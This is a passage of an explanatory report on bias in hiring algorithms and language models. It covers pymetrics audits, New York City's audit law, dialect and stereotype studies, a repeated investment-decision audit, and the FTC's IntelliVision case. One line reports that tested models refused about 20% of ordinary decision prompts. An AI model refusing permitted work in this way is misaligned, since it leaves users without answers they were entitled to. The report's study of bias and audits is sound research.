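Disparities were wider when applicants were grouped by both race and gender. About 44% of applications from Black women and 35% of those from Black men went to positions with adverse impact against their group. Part of the increase arises because each group is compared with the most-selected combination of race and gender, which usually has a higher selection rate than the most-selected race.

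### How pymetrics tested its models before use

The gaps are surprising because pymetrics tested every model against the four-fifths rule before using it. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe the procedure and a summer 2020 audit of it in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*.

For each job, the employer typically asked 50 to 100 of its best current employees to play the games. pymetrics then trained a model to distinguish their play from that of a sample of other people in its database. The training data contained no information on race or gender, so pymetrics could not have used group DRO on it.

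pymetrics tested the model on a separate reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players who had reported their race and gender, with equal proportions from each demographic group. It searched for a model that predicted well and had an impact ratio above 0.8 on this reference group, both when it recommended the top half of scores and when it recommended only the top 30%. If no model met the standard, the company did not deploy one.

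The auditors inspected the source code and records from seven completed projects. They confirmed that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and did not use race or gender as inputs to the models. They also tried and failed to get a biased model past the test by manipulating the data on current employees. A data scientist could have skipped the test, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

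pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university, and four of its employees are co-authors of the paper. The auditors received the money before delivering their findings and kept the right to publish unfavourable results. The narrow scope of the audit is a bigger limitation than the payment. The auditors agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or to test combinations of race and gender. They did not assess whether the games predict job performance, and they did not examine how deployed models treated real applicants.

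A model can pass the test on the reference group but fail it on applicants for a particular job. Suppose it recommends 50% of white players and 45% of Black players in the reference group, for a ratio of 0.9. If white applicants for a finance job play more like the firm's current employees than white players in general do, the model might recommend 65% of them. If it still recommends 45% of Black applicants, the ratio falls to 0.69. This is distribution shift within a racial group, and balancing the reference group by race does not protect against it.

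pymetrics told the auditors that it retested deployed models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. Wilson and colleagues considered this a reasonable safeguard but did not audit it. The later findings show that the company's checks did not prevent adverse impact. They do not show how quickly pymetrics responded, because the data would include applications that a model screened before its replacement.

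Nobody has established what caused the gaps. In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, an interview by Smith (2026), Sarah Bana guesses that behaviour in the games may act as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people inflate balloons, and someone living in poverty may have learned to treat risk differently from someone who has always been financially comfortable. She also suspects that many of the workforces that supplied the training data were not diverse, though the researchers could not observe their make-up.

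Harver, which acquired pymetrics in 2022, did not respond to a request for comment on the findings, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In a general statement on its website, Harver says it complies with EEOC guidelines and New York City's hiring law, but does not address the gaps in individual positions.

### When accuracy matters to the legal case

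Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but it is not automatically illegal. An employer can defend a selection procedure by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Applicants can still win if they show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance and could not tell whether such alternatives existed, so their findings do not establish that any employer broke the law. They also note that a 2025 executive order from President Trump has put liability for adverse impact under scrutiny, with unclear effects on enforcement.

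Accuracy is relevant to the employer's defence only if it measures how well the model predicts job performance. A pymetrics model could be very accurate at distinguishing current employees from other players and still be bad at predicting who would do the job well. If the firm had mostly hired and promoted people from one background, the model might just recognise that background. High worst-group accuracy on this task would mean that the model recognised current employees reliably in every racial group, but it would not be evidence that the model selected for job-related traits.

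A better test would compare the model's recommendations with later job performance, separately for each group. If the recommendations predicted performance well for white employees but no better than chance for Black employees, the employer would have a much weaker case for using them to reject Black applicants. A worst-group score could help here, although supervisors' ratings of performance can also contain label bias.

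Employers normally see only how the people they hire perform. Bana therefore advises them to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage, whatever the model recommends, and see how they do. Like Amsterdam's planned random checks, this would provide outcomes for people the usual process excludes.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first US jurisdiction to require bias audits of hiring algorithms. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted the detailed rules in April 2023, and they took effect that July.

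The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest rate. The law does not set a minimum for this ratio or require an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio. Employers also have some discretion to decide whether the law covers their software.

The rules allow a vendor to combine data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge all of these data before calculating the ratios, without separating them by position or even by employer. An audit that follows the example could miss the kind of gap they found.

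The audits of pymetrics illustrate the problem. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) covers 2022 applications to employers with a presence in New York City. That was the last year of the data that Bommasani and colleagues studied. The summary combines all the models, reports impact ratios of 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and gives an overall result of "pass".

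That pass means only that pymetrics's methods and evidence met the auditor's list of criteria. pymetrics ran the calculations itself, and the criteria permit a ratio below 0.8 if the company gives a justification. The auditor, BABL AI, also states that it did not certify the model as "bias-free".

In the 2025 audit, which used data from 2024, Black applicants had the highest recommendation rate of any racial group large enough to compare, at 59.0%, so their impact ratio was 1. A cover note, pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, concludes that the tools are "fair and unbiased", although the auditor again declined to certify that. The models may have improved since 2022, but the published figures cannot show whether they did, because the warehouse and finance jobs also produced a pooled ratio of 1.

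Pooling positions can help because many have too few applicants for a reliable test. Suppose a model recommends 180 of 300 white applicants and 13 of 30 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.72, but z is only about 1.8, so the position does not meet the definition of adverse impact. Combining positions gives a more precise estimate of the average gap. However, the EEOC's guidelines assess selection job by job, and people apply for particular jobs, not for an average across the vendor's models. An auditor could report the pooled ratio alongside the number of positions tested, the number that failed and the number with too little data.

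Employers have reason to ask for those figures. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) quotes Bana's view that the hiring firm, not its vendor, is legally responsible. But the law is still changing. In a case against Workday, another large supplier of hiring software, a judge has ruled that the vendor can also count as an employer under federal discrimination law.

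### When several employers reject the same people

If many employers use similar models, they may all reject the same person. Bommasani and colleagues call this systemic rejection. Even an audit of every position would miss this harm, because it arises across employers.

Suppose that in each racial group, 50 of 100 applicants would do well at either of two firms. Each firm's model recommends 40 of the suitable applicants and 10 of the others, so both models are 80% accurate for every group and recommend every group at the same rate (an impact ratio of 1). If the models reject the same suitable applicants, 10 in each group get no recommendation. If they reject different ones, every suitable applicant gets at least one recommendation, but worst-group accuracy is still 80%.

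In the pymetrics data, 10% of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average in the data, the figure would have been about 3%. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. That is also more than chance would predict, but it represents only about 21 people, so the evidence is much weaker than for four applications.

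Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that served more than one employer, but few people applied to two employers that used the same model. Repeated rejections probably happened more often because different models used the same information. pymetrics stored each person's game results for 330 days, so an applicant who had played the games for one employer could not play them again for another during that time.

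To see whether applying more widely would help, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants. Each of the 939 people with results was recommended by at least 52 models. But people do not apply to every job, so the researchers also limited each person to models that plausible fellow applicants had faced. Under that limit, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of complete rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

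Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which other researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejection in that experiment was about as common as chance would predict. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of repeated rejections in their own data may therefore be specific to screening by a single vendor. This comparison is weaker than it appears, because the earlier researchers designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability and experience, so employers who judged them independently would still tend to reject some of the same people.

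The researchers had no measure of applicants' quality, so they cannot say how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done well at the jobs. The mechanism is still concerning because a mistake in one set of game results can affect a person's applications to several employers.

Detecting such cases requires linking each person's results across employers. A vendor can do this, but a single employer cannot, and companies' annual workforce reports to the EEOC contain only anonymous totals. Discrimination law may also offer no remedy. If several models reject someone for playing a game a certain way, and that way of playing is equally common in every protected group, there is no adverse impact to investigate.

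## Equal scores and social stereotypes in language models

Each pymetrics model gave an applicant a yes or a no, which an employer could later compare with how well the person did the job. A language model can also write a reference, describe a neighbourhood or advise a student on what to study. These tasks usually have many acceptable answers and none recorded as correct, so accuracy can't be calculated for any group.

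Suppose a language model answers 90% of factual questions correctly, whether people write them in African American English or in standard American English. Its worst-group accuracy across the two dialects is 90%. If the model also suggests catering jobs to people who write in one dialect and legal careers to people who write in the other, the score stays at 90% because none of those suggestions counts as an error.

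Researchers therefore have to measure bias in open-ended text some other way. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 language models finish sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had not been further trained on instructions or human preferences, and some that had, favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others. Pan, Raj and Zhu, in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, point out that tests for associations chosen in advance can miss unexpected ones.

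### Robust training on human preferences

Human preferences can partly replace correct answers in training. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train the model to produce responses like it. If different groups prefer different responses, training on the average favours the majority. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, address this by applying the group DRO objective to preference data:

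$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_g}\big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\pi(x,y_w,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here π is the language model, D_g contains the choices of group g, x is a prompt that also names the group, y_w is the response the group preferred, and y_l is the one it rejected. The quantity h_π measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. The function σ converts this to a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply that number changes with h_π. The loss is therefore low when training has moved the model towards the group's choices. As in ordinary group DRO, the training program gives more weight to groups with high loss.

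Ramesh and colleagues tested the approach on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The dataset has 2,554 multiple-choice questions on topics such as politics, religion and race, and each country had answers to between 309 and 712 of them. For each question, a country's most popular answer counted as the preferred response and a randomly chosen alternative as the rejected one. The researchers trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using a version of the objective with a squared loss. They measured accuracy as how often the model ranked a country's popular answer above the alternative. Across five runs, robust training produced a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country than the same method without group weights. Robust training shifted weight towards two countries whose answers the model had already predicted poorly before preference training.

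This objective improves the model's fit to each country's stated preferences, but it need not change how the model describes people from that country. Because the prompt names the country, the model can learn to give Nigerian answers to Nigerian users and Japanese answers to Japanese users. It could still describe a Nigerian job applicant to a Japanese employer in the same stereotyped way as before. A closer fit could even reproduce prejudice. If most respondents in a country say they would not want a neighbour of another religion, a lower loss for that country means the model is more likely to give that answer.

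The training data can also leave out minority views within a country. If 55% of respondents choose one answer and 45% choose another, the data record the first as the whole country's preference. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to fit, and that focusing on the worst group may reduce average performance. They also describe a related method, MaxMin-RLHF, which learns a separate model of each subpopulation's preferences before training the language model to satisfy them robustly.

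Worst-group accuracy is still useful for some parts of this process. Many developers train a reward model to predict which response people would prefer, then use its predictions to train the language model. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models were about 4% less accurate, on average, on texts in African American English. Measuring accuracy separately for each dialect can reveal this problem because the predictions can be checked against people's recorded choices.

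### Judgements that change with dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a technique from linguistics in which listeners hear speech in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and standard American English and measured what the models predicted about the writers. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". Some experiments used 2,019 pairs with matching meanings, while others used unrelated tweets in the two dialects. The prompts never mentioned race.

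The models associated writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The jobs most strongly linked to the dialect included cook, soldier and guard, and the least linked included psychologist, professor and economist. In hypothetical criminal trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they favoured a death sentence over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

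These trials can't measure accuracy, because a tweet about a bad dream is not evidence of a crime and there is no correct verdict. They can still measure bias, because two texts with the same meaning should lead to the same verdict. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain their results.

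Larger models were better at predicting text in African American English, but they also had stronger negative associations with its speakers. Better word prediction for a minority dialect therefore need not reduce prejudice against the people who use it. This matters for robust training because DRO improved such prediction in the autocomplete experiment, though Hofmann and colleagues did not test DRO.

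Training on human feedback did not solve the problem either. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had this training, by scoring the adjectives each model associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average score rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the prompts named African Americans, but barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, when the prompts used the dialect without naming them. They note that common feedback datasets lack examples that would train models to treat the two dialects equally. Reweighting the groups in such a dataset, as robust preference training does, would not add those examples.

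Recent experiments have found similar bias in newer models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated African American English more negatively, and the gap was wider when both tweets in a pair appeared in one prompt, although other Llama models gave less consistent results. Side-by-side comparison is closer than separate rating to how an employer might use a model to rank applicants.

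Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect in the prompt, without naming a racial group, made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found more favourable associations when they openly named African Americans as a group. The different labels may explain the conflict, because training that discourages negative statements about a racial group may not affect statements about a way of writing.

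Kondapally and colleagues also trained a model to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the standard English version. This training aims to make the two ratings match, without anyone needing to know the correct rating. The training reduced the gap on some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but did not consistently reduce it when the model compared them side by side.

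Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the dialect test to housing. They wrote prompts about choosing a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate, and measured the probabilities that ten models assigned to adjectives such as "reliable" and "messy". Each of 260 statements appeared in four varieties of English. All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than they did standard American English, and Nigerian Pidgin fared worst overall. Nigerian Standard English did better than standard American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became more personal. Nationality alone therefore cannot explain the pattern, and the variety's prestige seems to matter too. A language model produced the Nigerian versions and two native speakers checked them, so the results may not fully reflect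 how Nigerians write.

### Stereotypes in models that pass bias tests

Some bias tests have correct answers. One asks ambiguous questions, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, did not work hard enough to keep their job. The correct response is that there is not enough information. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 answered 98% of these ambiguous questions correctly. A model that was 98% accurate on the questions about each group would have a nearly perfect worst-group score.

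Bai and colleagues then tested GPT-4 and seven other models with a word association task. The prompt gives a model two words for social groups, such as "girl" and "boy", and asks it to assign one of them to each word in a list. The bias score is

$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(a,X_a)}{N(a,X_a)+N(a,X_b)}+\frac{N(b,X_b)}{N(b,X_a)+N(b,X_b)}-1$$

where a and b are the groups, X_a and X_b are the words stereotypically linked to each, and N counts the words from a set that the model assigned to a group. A score of 1 means that every assignment follows the stereotype, 0 means no bias, and −1 means that every assignment reverses it. In one example, GPT-4 assigned "girl" to five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" to five of seven scientific ones. That gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. Across all eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes concerning race, gender, religion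 and health.

Another test measured bias in the models' decisions. For example, a model would write short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then recommend who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. An unbiased model would follow the stereotype half the time. The models followed it significantly more often on average, and again showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. They refused to answer about 20% of the decision prompts.

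GPT-4 was much less biased when it considered one person at a time. For example, it approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time. This difference was smaller than when it had to assign one subject to a woman and the other to a man. An auditor who tests applications separately could therefore miss bias that appears when an employer asks the model to compare applicants.

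The association test has produced similar results on other models. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports an average score of 0.38 over 12,000 trials in medical settings. DeepSeek-Chat scored 0.47, ChatGPT-4o 0.45, and Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, 0.22. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that training intended to align models with human values can increase bias on word association tasks, apparently because it makes the models less sensitive to race.

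None of these dialect and association studies tested models trained with group DRO. Their results show forms of bias that worst-group accuracy cannot measure, but they are not evidence that robust training fails to remove those biases.

### Do association tests predict harmful decisions?

Pairing the word "boy" with "physics" harms no one by itself, and critics doubt that association tests reveal much about harmful decisions. The Implicit Association Test, the original test for people, measures how quickly they pair words, and psychologists have found mixed evidence that its results predict behaviour. In a similar dispute about language models, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Bai, Wang and colleagues, cites research that found little correlation between bias in models' internal representations of words and bias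 in their applications.

They reply that their test measures a model's responses rather than its internal representations, and that the results are related to its decisions. For GPT-4, a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. If the odds were even at a score of 0, the probability of a discriminatory decision at a score of 1 would be about 73%.

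This is weaker support than it seems, because Bai and colleagues calculated the relationship by having GPT-4 complete the association task and then make a related decision within the same prompt. The stereotyped word pairs were already in the text when GPT-4 made its decision and may have influenced it. The decision tasks were also closely matched to the associations, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge may make the tasks less realistic. In one, the model decides which of two preschoolers, one Black and one white, should draw the word "painful" and which should draw "joyful".

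The critics are right that a high association score does not establish that a model will treat real applicants unfairly. Bai and colleagues themselves recommend the test as a first indicator of a problem. They do not necessarily want a model with no stereotyped associations, because it might not recognise stereotypes in other people's writing. The dialect experiments come closer to real decisions, but they have the model decide a murder case from one tweet, which no court does. A more direct test would give a model the kind of decision its users plan to delegate and change only the details that signal a person's group.

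### An audit repeated after a year

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) ran such a test on investment decisions. A model read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how many euros to offer. The profiles differed only in the founder's gender, origin and university. The name signalled origin, and the name and pronouns signalled gender. Three universities were elite, such as Harvard, and three were less prestigious, such as the University of Utah. Each model received 5,400 requests per pitch, 25 for each combination of 36 names and six universities.

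Facchini sent 248,400 requests to models from five providers in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. There is no correct investment in an imaginary company, so Facchini compared amounts instead of accuracy. Each effect in the table is the difference in the average amount divided by the standard deviation, so the effects can be compared between models. A positive number means the model favoured elite graduates or women.

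| Model in September 2025, then September 2026 | Effect of an elite university | Effect of being a woman |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, both years | 0.47, then 0.37 | 0.18, then 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, then 3.7 Flash | 0.42, then 0.41 | 0.22, then 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, then V4-Pro | 0.24, then 0.77 | 0.19, then 0.54 |
| Mistral Large 2411, then 2512 | 0.23, then 0.51 | 0.07, then 0.19 |

On this pitch, all 16 tests over the 13 months favoured founders from elite universities, and all 16 favoured women. Facchini does not claim that the preference for elite graduates is unfair, because a university degree may be relevant to an investor. The study examines whether the result of a bias audit still describes a model a year later.

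GPT-4.1 is the best test of this because it was the only model from 2025 still available under the same name and through the same service. Facchini used identical prompts in both years. The advantage of an elite university fell from €16,950 to €12,966, and an advantage for founders with French names over those with white American names disappeared. In a joint test of nine effects, the change in the overall pattern was one that would occur by chance about one time in 200. But none of the nine changes was statistically significant on its own in the strictest test, which allows for differences between individual names and for the number of comparisons. The evidence that the overall pattern changed is therefore good, but the evidence that any particular bias changed is much weaker.

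Five weeks after the second test, GPT-4.1's preference for elite graduates was almost the same, at 0.38. This makes ordinary variation between tests a less likely explanation for the change over the year. But other models may vary considerably. The same preference in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over those five weeks, although the model name in its responses stayed the same. Facchini repeated each test only once, which is not enough to estimate normal variation. There is also no record of which model produced the 2025 responses. OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that these changes can affect a model's output, but there is no documentation that this happened to GPT-4.1.

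When a provider replaces a model, the same bias may appear in a different part of the decision. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded about 62% of founders from elite universities and 55% of the others. Its successor funded about 91% of the elite group and 57% of the others. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher one fell from 0.89 to 0.63, which would fail the four-fifths rule if that rule covered education. Yet among founders who received funding, the gap in the average amount shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at those amounts would conclude that the bias had decreased.

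The choice of statistic also affects the comparison for Mistral. Its effect in the table more than doubled, but the gap in euros fell from €24,084 to €19,691. The newer model's investments varied much less, so its gap was larger relative to that variation even though it was smaller in euros.

These changes are a problem for rules like New York City's, which let employers rely on a hiring audit for up to a year. Facchini found that providers' stated notice periods for retiring widely available models ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model despite a general policy of six, although OpenAI's policy allows less for safety or compliance reasons. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which it announced in a list of updates on its website. None of the public contracts Facchini examined guaranteed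 that a particular model would stay the same.

Facchini recommends that organisations use a fixed version of a model where possible, record which version answers each request, and repeat the audit when the provider announces a change. They should also keep the exact prompts to distinguish a change in the model from a change in the test. An organisation that runs a model on its own computers avoids much of this problem because it can decide when to change the model. Others also need to repeat the test at regular intervals, because GPT-4.1's pattern changed without an announcement. They need to run it several times on each occasion to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

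## What evidence a claim of no bias needs, from the IntelliVision case

The auditor of pymetrics's hiring models declined to certify them as "bias-free". In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, accused another company, the face-recognition firm IntelliVision, of advertising "zero gender or racial bias" without evidence.

### The complaint against IntelliVision

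IntelliVision sells its software to other manufacturers, and its parent company's products include a home security system that residents can unlock by scanning their faces. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, IntelliVision promised "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces" on its website at various times between late 2018 and early 2024.

The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no testing to support this claim. IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, in 2019, 2022 and 2023. NIST's public results indicated that the algorithms' error rates differed by sex and region of birth, although the complaint does not give the size of the gaps. The company had made the "millions of faces" by altering images of about 100,000 people to create several variants of each.

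The case was about missing evidence. It did not involve group DRO or any other kind of robust training, and IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. But a company that advertised "zero bias" because it had used group DRO would be making the same mistake, since using a training method does not show how the trained model performs when tested.

A high accuracy score might not have supported the claim either. Face recognition can fail to recognise the right person (a false non-match) or accept the wrong one (a false match). The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* describes NIST results available by mid-2024, in which many algorithms recognised 98% to 99% of genuine matches in every demographic group. But false match rates were often more than 100 times higher in the worst-served group than in the best-served one.

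Suppose a system wrongly rejects 1% of genuine users in each of two groups, but accepts one stranger in 10,000 in group A and one in 100 in group B. On a test with equal numbers of genuine users and strangers, it is 99.5% accurate for group A and 99.0% accurate for group B, so its worst-group accuracy is 99%. But if police compared a suspect's photograph with those of 1,000 innocent people from the same group, they would expect about ten false matches in group B and 0.1 in group A.

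### Which meaning of bias a company has to support

All five FTC commissioners approved the complaint, but it did not define bias. Ferguson (2024) argued in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that unequal error rates are only one possible definition. Other definitions might depend on the developers' intentions, how carefully they tried to avoid artificial disparities, or whether a disparity reflects a real difference between groups.

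IntelliVision had not told buyers which definition of bias it meant, so Ferguson concluded that the company needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation of its claim, including equal false positive and false negative rates.

A reasonable buyer of a hiring or welfare model might take "no bias" to mean both equal error rates and predictive parity, which generally conflict when base rates differ between groups. An unqualified claim of zero bias may then be impossible to support, however the company trained the model. The company can avoid this problem by stating which measure it used.

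### The testing the FTC requires

The FTC approved the final order 5–0 after receiving no public comments. *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, dates the order to mid-January 2025.

Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, IntelliVision may not claim that its face recognition is accurate, effective or unbiased unless it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim. Qualified people must conduct and evaluate the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. The company must record:

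- the date, method and results of every test
- the source and number of the images, and of the different people in them
- any changes to the images, such as different lighting or angles
- demographic and skin-tone information, if applicable
- anything that qualifies or contradicts the results

The last item would cover results like those from NIST, which IntelliVision left out of its advertising. The order lasts at least 20 years, and the FTC can seek a civil penalty of up to $51,744 for each violation.

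However, the order does not specify a measure of bias, a list of groups or a minimum number of people. IntelliVision could perhaps meet the testing requirement with a worst-group accuracy test, but it could then honestly claim only what that test measured. It must give the records to the FTC on request but does not have to publish them. The order does not bind other companies, but they are still subject to the ban on deceptive advertising that it enforces.

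### How US enforcement has changed

The FTC has since become more reluctant to restrict AI products. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose writing software could generate false product reviews. The law firm Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) calls this the FTC's first action under a White House instruction to review all its past orders and remove undue burdens on AI. The FTC said it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do. In January 2026, the FTC's *In the Matter of Intellivision Technologies Corp* page still listed the final order against IntelliVision.

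A larger change came in July 2026, when the FTC, with Ferguson now its chairman, proposed a policy on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reported that companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses could be violating the federal law against unfair or deceptive practices. Complying with Colorado's law against AI discrimination could also violate it. The FTC had acted against IntelliVision under the same federal law for claiming to have removed bias, whereas the proposal concerns companies that try to remove it.

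The FTC reasons that a company may deceive people if it steers a model's output in ways they would not reasonably expect. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says that truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent this deception. The public comment period closed on July 31, 2026.

In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of falsely treating every attempt to correct bias as a loss of accuracy. The Center is right that correcting bias does not always reduce accuracy. Group DRO, for example, raised average accuracy on Waterbirds but lowered it on CelebA.

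### What fairness measures can show about discrimination

A company can describe its error rates honestly and still break discrimination law. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights commissioned Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, to examine how far fairness measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination. For the report, *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, Weerts (2026) reviewed the research and interviewed 14 data professionals from Dutch public and semi-public organisations.

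With few exceptions, Dutch law prohibits treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as sex or nationality. It also prohibits neutral-looking rules that particularly disadvantage a protected group, unless the organisation can justify them. To be justified, such a rule must serve a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary for achieving it, and not cause harm out of proportion to the benefit.

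Weerts concludes that comparing groups' selection rates or error rates resembles the first part of this test, determining whether a group is worse off. Even for that part, the organisation has to decide which outcome is a disadvantage, which characteristics the law protects, whom to compare and how large a difference requires action. There is no fixed threshold, and the US four-fifths rule does not apply in the Netherlands.

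One of her examples is an algorithm that selects 60% of male job applicants and 33% of female ones. Among applicants with little work experience, it selects 40% of men and 30% of women. Among those with a lot, it selects 80% of both. These figures imply that half the men but only about 6% of the women have a lot of experience. If as many women as men had it, the algorithm would select 55% of women, so experience accounts for 22 points of the 27-point gap. The employer cannot tell from these figures whether the job requires that experience, and if it doesn't, the difference in experience explains most of the gap without justifying it.

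Worst-group accuracy is most relevant in law when an error is itself the disadvantage. In 2022, the institute concluded in an interim decision that exam-monitoring software could indirectly disadvantage students by race if its face detection worked less well on darker skin. Students with darker skin might then have to wait longer to start their exams. In fraud detection, by contrast, Weerts counts selection for a check as a disadvantage even if it does not lead to a penalty. The share of each group that the model selects then matters more than accuracy.

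Weerts concludes that training methods do not effectively prevent discrimination when they aim for a fairness target without addressing the cause of a disparity. One of her examples, penalising a model for errors about people with a migration background, is close to group DRO. None of the 14 professionals used such methods.

Weerts's conclusion is too broad if it means that these methods never help. On chest X-rays, group DRO and similar methods closed a large age gap in missed diagnoses at the hospital that supplied the data. The interviews show only that the methods were unpopular with a small group of professionals. But she is right that developers need to know the cause. If past managers unfairly rejected some women, a model that equalises error rates measured against those decisions may select more women without selecting the ones who deserved the job.

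### Dutch guidance and the EU AI Act

*Samenvatting Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen*, a summary from the institute (in Dutch, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens), recommends that a lawyer, a data scientist and an expert in the field assess an algorithm together. They should describe the possible disadvantage in plain language before they choose a measure. If an algorithm selects a protected group too often without justification and the organisation cannot fix it, the organisation must not use it.

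When there is too little data to tell whether a variable disadvantages a group, the institute advises leaving the variable out. This is cautious but may harm that group. Weerts notes that a history of diabetes in pregnancy helps predict heart disease in women, so a model without it may be less accurate for them. Other variables may also act as proxies for the one left out.

Nearly 30 Dutch organisations, including government bodies, universities and campaign groups, have also written a technical agreement on profiling algorithms, according to *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in Cursor, the Eindhoven university's magazine. The agreement explains how to use fairness methods properly, but it is not binding.

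Tim Peute, a policy adviser at the institute, told Cursor that the EU's AI Act will legally require providers to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate bias in their data. Weerts said in January 2026 that the Act also lets organisations use sensitive personal data to test high-risk systems for discrimination, under strict conditions. This could make worst-group testing easier, because European privacy law generally prohibits using data on characteristics such as ethnicity.

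An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including these duties, to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Existing discrimination law still applies during the delay, so a Dutch employer has to justify a hiring algorithm that puts women at a disadvantage.

### Evidence for narrow and broad claims

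The table lists claims that a company might make about a model, from narrow to broad.

| Claim | What worst-group accuracy contributes | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model is accurate for the named groups in a test set | The lowest accuracy of any group | The number of people in each group, the margin of error, and the source of the labels |
| Error rates are similar across groups | A limit on the gap, if the groups are cells of label and social attribute | True and false positive rates for each group, and evidence that the labels are sound |
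| The model is robust to a changed mix of groups | A minimum for overall accuracy, if examples within each group stay similar | Tests at other places and times, in case the examples change |
| Selection does not differ between groups | Very little, since a high score can require unequal selection when base rates differ | Selection rates among real applicants, for each decision and for combinations of groups |
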